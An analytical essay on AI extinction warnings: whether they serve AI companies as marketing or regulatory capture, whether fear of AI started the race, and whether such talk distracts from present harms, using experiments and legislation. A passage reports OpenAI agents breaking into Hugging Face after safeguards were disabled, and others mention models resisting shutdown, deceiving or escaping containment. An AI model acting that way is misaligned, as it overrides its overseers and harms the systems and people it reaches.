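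Some warnings fit the evidence better than others. The one-sentence statement of 2023 contained no probability and no expensive demands, and with researchers' medians at 5% it is hard to call alarmist. Hubinger's figure, more than 10% for the death of all humans within ten years, goes well beyond the surveys, whose respondents were considering a broader outcome and mostly had no deadline. He may have good reasons, but the public can't check them, and the break-ins so far don't justify the figure. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies a probability close to 100%. No survey, tournament or incident comes near to supporting that, so the claim depends on the book's own argument. A reader who finds a gap in that argument can reasonably call the title alarmist and still want the models tested.

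## Whether extinction warnings serve the AI companies

The public can't check the reasoning behind a figure like Hubinger's, so people reasonably ask what he and his employer gain by publishing it. Critics have accused the companies of using warnings to advertise their products and to obtain rules that keep smaller rivals out. They also say the warnings have drawn money and talent into AI, bringing the danger closer. Critics often make these charges together, but they need different evidence. A company that uses fear to advertise or lobby stands to gain from it, and usually means to. Warnings could have sped up the AI race even if everyone who issued them was honest and gained nothing from it.

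### Danger as a selling point

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a company worth over a trillion dollars has to be selling something extraordinary, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. He jokes that if AI can do that, it can surely answer some of your work emails. He accepts that the risks may be real but thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

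Extinction warnings work as marketing for AI companies only if customers or investors take danger as a sign of ability and spend more as a result. The extra spending also has to exceed what the companies lose when the warnings scare people off or attract regulators. Customers have little reason to see danger as a sign of ability, because most stories about AI killing people involve a system that ignores what its owner wants, which is a serious defect in a product. Investors might find the link more persuasive, since they are betting on how powerful the technology will become.

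Serazio's research suggests that the companies see ordinary customers this way too. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. So when companies pay to reach the public, they try to make AI look helpful. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular, and talk of extinction seems unlikely to change that.

The evidence about investors is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's post. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock-market launch ever. So the headlines about extinction did not put investors off. It is unclear whether they attracted any, because investors could also look at the company's products and sales. In 2025, Nvidia, which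 makes the chips that most AI runs on, became the first company worth $5 trillion while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dismissing talk of doom.

Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could cost them money. Its prospectus lists "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" among the possible results (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). This is weak evidence, since lawyers put almost everything that might go wrong into a prospectus, and about 100 of this one's 335 pages deal with risks (Newsroom America, 2026, *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative*).

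Serazio's argument is stronger if a company is selling a reputation for caution. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, and customers will pay extra for care only if they think AI is dangerous. A bank choosing between two chatbots may prefer the one whose maker worries more. In that case a warning can help one company even while it hurts the industry. The warning can still be sincere. Volvo has used its concern about crashes to sell cars for decades, and its engineers presumably share that concern.

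Philip Ball thinks the companies gain authority as well as sales. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. This may explain why journalists treat a programmer's guess about human extinction as expert testimony. But the industry has at most amplified an older fear. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling AI.

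### What insiders say in private, and what they give up

The little testimony there is suggests that executives sound more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were mainly a sales technique. In the post where he denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers who express fear in private soften their language for the press. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but Hubinger confirmed the fear under his own name, and even Marcus accepts that it is sincere.

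Amodei's behavior on television also fits badly with the advertising theory. In September the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares, who is angry about the exchange, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res, 2026). The year before, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He played the danger down in front of a huge audience, two months before his company's stock-market launch. Doing so could also be a commercial decision, but it is the opposite of the one Serazio describes.

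People who leave AI companies sometimes lose money or risk losing it. Coxon gave up shares that were about to vest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth, although OpenAI later dropped the threat and let him keep them. Few people would take that risk for a publicity campaign. If OpenAI regarded warnings as free advertising, it is also odd that it asked departing employees not to criticize it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a complaint by whistleblowers who said the company had restricted employees from telling regulators about safety risks.

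The sincerity of a whole company is harder to judge. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed inconsistent with its warnings. Amodei replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his list, which includes support for state regulation, strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, a clash with the Pentagon and the delayed release of a model called Mythos.

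Amodei pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of Anthropic's commercial sacrifices. Delaying Mythos, for example, postponed sales but also publicized how powerful the model was. Refusing Chinese customers is harder to explain as publicity. I think the motive for each sacrifice matters less than how many there are. What matters most is whether the company gives up more as the sums grow, and its record on that is mixed.

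### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

A warning from someone who profits by it deserves less weight. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. A company that gains from issuing a warning might do so 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, so its warning should leave the listener's estimate at 5%. An employee who would lose a fortune by speaking out might do so 40% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. The employee's warning should raise the listener's estimate from 5% to about 17%.

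A company's profit motive is a reason to disregard its warning about extinction, which should leave our estimate of the risk where it was before the warning. Critics often go further and treat the motive as a reason to think the warning is false. That would follow only if companies were more likely to warn when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and nobody has given a reason to believe that.

Companies can also profit from reassuring the public. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives have usually played down the risks of their products, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic should also discount Huang's optimism, because Huang owns shares in Nvidia. Readers can examine the arguments and evidence without trusting either man.

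### Whether investment follows the warnings

Marcus writes that whenever doomers scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself dangerous.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, and warnings of extinction increased too. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise in funding. They think ChatGPT's success explains both, because it excited investors and alarmed people who had thought such systems were decades away.

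The order of events supports them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced an investment reported at $10 billion in January 2023. The pause letter came two months later, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came in May. But a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't prove there was none, and an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, co-wrote the paper. Nobody seems to have run a better test, such as comparing companies that warn with similar ones that don't, or looking at funding after warnings that weren't prompted by a new product.

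Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, with that as its only aim. Investors valued it at $32 billion within a year, although it had no product. This could support Marcus's argument, but Sutskever was also one of the most admired researchers in the field, and investors might have backed him whatever he called the company.

### Rules that keep rivals out

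In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, the White House adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

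The strategy Sacks alleged can work because complying with rules has fixed costs. A compliance office that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but half of revenue at a startup with $10 million. To prove his accusation, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic sought rules that burden small companies in this way.

The law that Anthropic had just endorsed is a poor example. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei made this point in a rebuttal and added that startups are among Anthropic's most important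 customers. A company approaching the revenue threshold would have to prepare for the law, but a startup that builds an app on someone else's model would not.

Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 fits the charge better. He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is a common way to keep competitors out, though he wanted to exempt smaller companies. But TIME reported that June that OpenAI had also lobbied European Union officials to weaken the AI Act, and in 2025 the company asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. This lobbying suggests that OpenAI was not seeking strict rules to protect its lead.

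The rest of the industry mostly fought regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic first pressed for changes that weakened the bill, then said the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. In 2025, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta backed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which Amodei publicly opposed.

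The AI industry's political donations are similarly split. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict state rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups by early 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Most of the industry's money was therefore not going toward using fear of AI to win favorable rules.

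Anthropic's conduct in 2026 provides better evidence of self-interest. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would have outside evaluators check AI companies for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Companies could then choose the most lenient evaluator.

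The draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of releasing it. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year.

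He also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals that left out some of what it wants. Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

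This would protect Anthropic and every other frontier developer from the government, but it would not keep startups out of the market. Hashim traces it to the company's bad experiences with the Trump administration, a more sympathetic motive than greed but still a self-interested one. So Sacks appears to have been wrong about the method, but people who worry that Anthropic will shape the rules to suit itself have better evidence than he did.

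### Whether fear of AI started the race

Marcus's complaint about money is much more convincing for the years before ChatGPT. Warnings sped up the race only if they led people to start or fund laboratories, and if AI would have advanced more slowly without those laboratories. The founders' own words are strong evidence for the first condition.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Its mission as Hassabis has described it, to solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else, reflects ambition more than fear. But Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". One of DeepMind's early investors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear extinction from AI after reading Yudkowsky.

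Fear of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, helped create OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December. In a 2017 email, Sutskever reminded Musk that one of their goals was to avoid a dictatorship created with AI, and that Musk feared Hassabis might create one.

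Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company later explained that it expected AI to have an impact like that of the industrial revolution, but "we aren't confident it will go well". Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't explain that investment. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else".

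How much sooner AI advanced as a result is far less clear. Google had a large AI research group before OpenAI existed, and in 2017 its researchers, who weren't trying to prevent extinction, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. After ChatGPT became hugely popular, Google rushed to release a rival. OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by a year or more, though other companies would have started it eventually.

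Amodei's defense is that careful companies at the frontier make the others more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Calvin's list also included deals for $500 billion worth of computing and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei calls such things ordinary business, and they are for a company that has to stay at the frontier, but this means that his strategy also speeds up the race.

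The history supports a limited version of Marcus's charge. Early warnings reached a few rich and talented people, and several of them decided to build the dangerous technology first. A warning to voters or legislators in 2026 need not have the same effect, since they can't respond by founding an AI laboratory.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.

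The signers disagree about nearly everything else. Soares, who wants superintelligence banned, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers include Marcus, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Judea Pearl, a winner of computing's Turing Award. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Some of them have business interests of their own, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, but neither their motives nor Amodei's settle the matter.

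Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out three complaints from the organizers, who say Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, abandoned its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The change of policy is documented, and the company's early position on SB 1047 and its leaked draft lend support to the complaint about lobbying. The two sides disagree mainly about what "safe" should mean. Amodei compares Anthropic with its competitors, while the signers compare it with what they think the danger demands. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, which would make both sides right.

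Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, though Amodei's reply to Calvin addresses many of the same points. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei has since asked Congress again to regulate every frontier company, and that his request was poorly received.

The statement counts against the view that extinction warnings are company propaganda, because people who issue such warnings tried to embarrass Anthropic shortly before its biggest payday. It also supports part of Serazio's case, since the signers agree that Anthropic profits from its reputation for caution. But they don't conclude that the danger is invented, and Soares complains that Amodei plays it down.

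## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have argued since 2023 that warnings about extinction could do harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. This objection is harder to dismiss than the charge that the warnings are salesmanship, because it applies even to a sincere warning from someone with nothing to gain.

### The argument as critics make it

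Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the 2023 pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, massive data theft, the explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. That was not quite fair, since the letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and proposed watermarking AI-generated media, which they supported. They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes machines sound responsible for what companies do with them.

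In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made a more specific and testable claim in October 2023. She said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislative attention.

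Ball revived the argument in the week after Coxon's post. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks existential claims may hide such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Gebru returned to the subject in October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says executives market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

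Some critics also question whether the risk is urgent. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan point out that a pandemic and the war in Ukraine were already happening. They argue that if the signatories of the statement on extinction thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should have shut down their data centers at once. But a danger ten years away can be urgent if the precautions take ten years to prepare.

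*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) sorts the dangers of AI into two levels, documented and speculative. It argues that governments should act on the documented dangers and that the speculative ones "divert attention to science fiction". But its entry for lost jobs, which it counts as documented, cites more than 300 million jobs at risk. That figure is also a forecast, so the two levels do not cleanly separate documented harms from speculative ones.

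### The missing premise

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the objection from articles like these as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public attention toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. They conclude that talk of existential risk does distract people from those harms.

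Leaving aside the effects on investment and corporate influence, they find limited evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. Their example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows only that a company will respond to a scandal. They have better evidence about politicians. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also argue that the four effects don't establish distraction, because one cause can sometimes gain attention and resources without another losing them, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs.

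Their reconstruction requires critics to prove too much. As worded, the premise about effects is true only if all four effects occur, but one is enough to support the critics' objection. If extinction talk did nothing except distract legislators from fraud and deepfakes, Buolamwini would still be right.

The reconstruction also leaves out the most important assumption, that attention is limited and attention to extinction leaves less for present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema by the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues, comes closer to stating this assumption. They argue that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

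But attention to AI, though finite, can grow, so whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on how much it increases the total. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. Then a researcher resigns and publishes a frightening post, and extinction's share jumps to 40%. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall from 90 to 60. If the total rises to 150, there are still 90, and if it rises to 200, there are 120, even though present harms get a smaller share than before.

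The answer may differ between a reader's worries, a newspaper's pages, a legislature's calendar and a foundation's budget.

### What readers worry about

The only direct experiments have been on readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them online with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

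The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

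Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. Readers of those headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

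To test for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi looked at what the same headlines did to ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
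| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which is the largest change in the table and just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and found a small rise. Its published p-value, before correction, implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The headlines may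 have slightly reduced the perceived impact of present harms, but there is no sign that they led people to disregard those harms.

The impact question, the only measure that hints at distraction, is also difficult to interpret. Participants thought existential harms were less likely than present ones, which is sensible, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people would knowingly say that human extinction matters about as much as biased software. Perhaps many answers were near the top of the scale, or people took the question to mean something else. This measure therefore deserves less trust than the others.

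A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared reading about extinction with reading nothing. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about fraud, and the distraction argument is mainly about such replacements. The experiments also measured the effect of one short reading, so they can't show what years of coverage do or how people reacted to the break-ins of 2026. Nor does people's worry about bias mean that research on it gets funded. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, concluding only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

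*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, interprets the experiments the same way. They are evidence against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from present harms, but they don't show whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### From worry to attention

Research on climate change suggests why it matters to distinguish worry from attention. Psychologists have long suspected that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using the arrival of COVID-19. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and June 2020,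 concern about the climate hardly fell either.

Public conversation shrank, however. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* describes work by the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, who found that as the pandemic worsened, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. The same could happen with AI. People might still dislike biased hiring software but talk about it less, so politicians would hear less about it. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, though, because the pandemic and climate change are separate subjects. An article about AI and extinction can easily mention deepfakes, and a reader drawn to AI by one may learn about the other.

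News coverage doesn't appear to neglect present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. Journalists gave more prominence than researchers to tangible harms such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental damage. Misinformation ranked only seventh among the risks in the academic papers, 46% of which mentioned it, but played a larger role in the news. The comparison can't show how much journalists would have written about present harms if nobody had warned of extinction, and it was published more than a year before Coxon's post.

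Ball also complains that talk of doom in the media hides who is responsible. Many reporters said that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet. She thinks OpenAI simply lacked proper security. The outside report that OpenAI commissioned called the agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" with their own "workstreams", and the linguist Brigitte Nerlich observed that it never described the company's own role in such terms.

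This is a better argument than the one about crowding out, and the experiments on headlines don't address it. A reader can be alarmed about AI and still blame the wrong party. But people who warn of extinction can also hold the companies responsible. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name, and the signers of the November statement accused Anthropic by name. "Gone rogue" is a bad description of a security failure, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

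### Money and searches

When extinction warnings first became prominent in 2023, there was little sign that they were drawing money away from work on present harms. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

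Foundations take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may partly reflect what they thought before the warnings. Later figures are better evidence. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program to give people more say over how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy. Without the extinction warnings, some of that money might have come sooner or there might have been more of it, but the total clearly grew.

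Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches, which are weaker evidence. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" rose after the spring of 2023, while those for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. ChatGPT had raised interest in AI generally, so the rises prove little. A regression meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally gave mixed results. More searches about existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method would work only if nothing else drove both searches about existential risk and searches about present harms, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

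### What legislators have passed

Legislation is a fairer test of the distraction argument, since critics such as Ball mainly want new laws and legislators have limited time. Early evidence went against the argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive".

In 2025 and 2026 the United States legislated more on present harms than on catastrophic risks. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risks. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted in 38 states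 during the 2025 sessions, most of them about AI already in use. Only California and New York enacted laws that year on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

Those two states were also among the first to regulate companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Newsom signed SB 53, the law on frontier models, on September 29, 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break. New York's rules on companion chatbots took effect that November, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier law in December. If work on severe risks left legislators no time for other AI issues, these two states would have been among the least likely to regulate companion chatbots.

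Efforts to regulate AI's present harms have fared worst in hiring and firing. An Illinois ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and other decisions, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

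The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers both kinds of risk. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and since August 2025 developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. The rules for AI used in hiring and lending were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027.

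Business opposition explains the delays to the rules on hiring much better than fear of extinction does, although the dates alone could suggest distraction, since the rules on severe risks arrived on time. The Commission's reason for its delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and businesses had been pressing for lighter rules. In Colorado, too, companies complained about the cost of complying.

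South Korea addresses both concerns in a single law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loans, and requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to manage those models' risks. The government promised at least a year without fines, so the law's effect on either kind of harm is still unclear.

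This evidence doesn't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed 120 measures instead of 100. But efforts to address present harms and catastrophic risks have often succeeded or failed together. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed both its protections against bias and its safety reporting. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the proposed ban on state AI laws. Child-safety campaigners and people worried about catastrophic risk had both opposed the ban, and neither group would have been as strong alone.

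Narayanan has changed his mind for similar reasons. When Hoes and Gilardi published their study, he wrote that he had known for more than a year that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He accepted the finding about individual opinion and added that the fear about policy had not come true either. Since Biden's order, he said, AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

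### Where one concern does cost the other

Time at a summit is fixed, so a session on one subject leaves less time for others. At Britain's 2023 summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with severe dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers argued that existing international bodies and national governments could best handle present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, but it still left people who worry about discrimination with one of the four risk roundtables.

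The remit of a government institute involves a more lasting trade-off. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, including AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, none of which will pay for studies of biased hiring software. The institute has some of the best technical staff in any government, so its choice of focus comes closer than any law to what Buolamwini feared.

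Even here, extinction talk is only part of the explanation. Ministers presented the new name as a turn toward national security and economic growth, and several dangers on the institute's list, such as fraud and child abuse images, are present harms. The government might have made much the same change if superintelligence had never been discussed.

Researchers also face trade-offs in their own work. Swoboda and colleagues cite the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This could be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but nearly useless against a system that resists shutdown. Other work serves both purposes. Better methods for finding out why a model made a decision could expose discrimination in loan decisions or deception by a powerful agent. As grant programs fund more work that serves both purposes, each side has less to lose from the other's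 success.

Independent research could also help both sides. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that AI publications are a poor basis for policy because too many come from company laboratories or from academic groups that depend heavily on industry money. They wanted attention to go to present harms, but a regulator who doubts a company's claim that its hiring tool is fair has the same reason to doubt its claim that a new model can't escape.

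### Whether present harms crowd out severe ones

People who fear extinction sometimes accuse their critics of neglecting a serious risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) criticizes the *Nature* editorial for dismissing a danger that it had no expertise to rule out. He argues, in line with the threshold test, that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. He calls the editorial's kind of dismissiveness "little short of reckless" and draws a parallel with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers at a NASA contractor, under pressure from NASA officials, overruled their own engineers' warnings.

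His principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop talking about extinction altogether, but it doesn't settle how to divide attention between two dangers that both deserve some. That also depends on what the attention would achieve. An extra investigator, for example, might do far more against fraud this year than against superintelligence. Price argues that the two kinds of risk should be handled together, partly because decisions about AI today limit the choices available later, and partly because separate communities waste effort.

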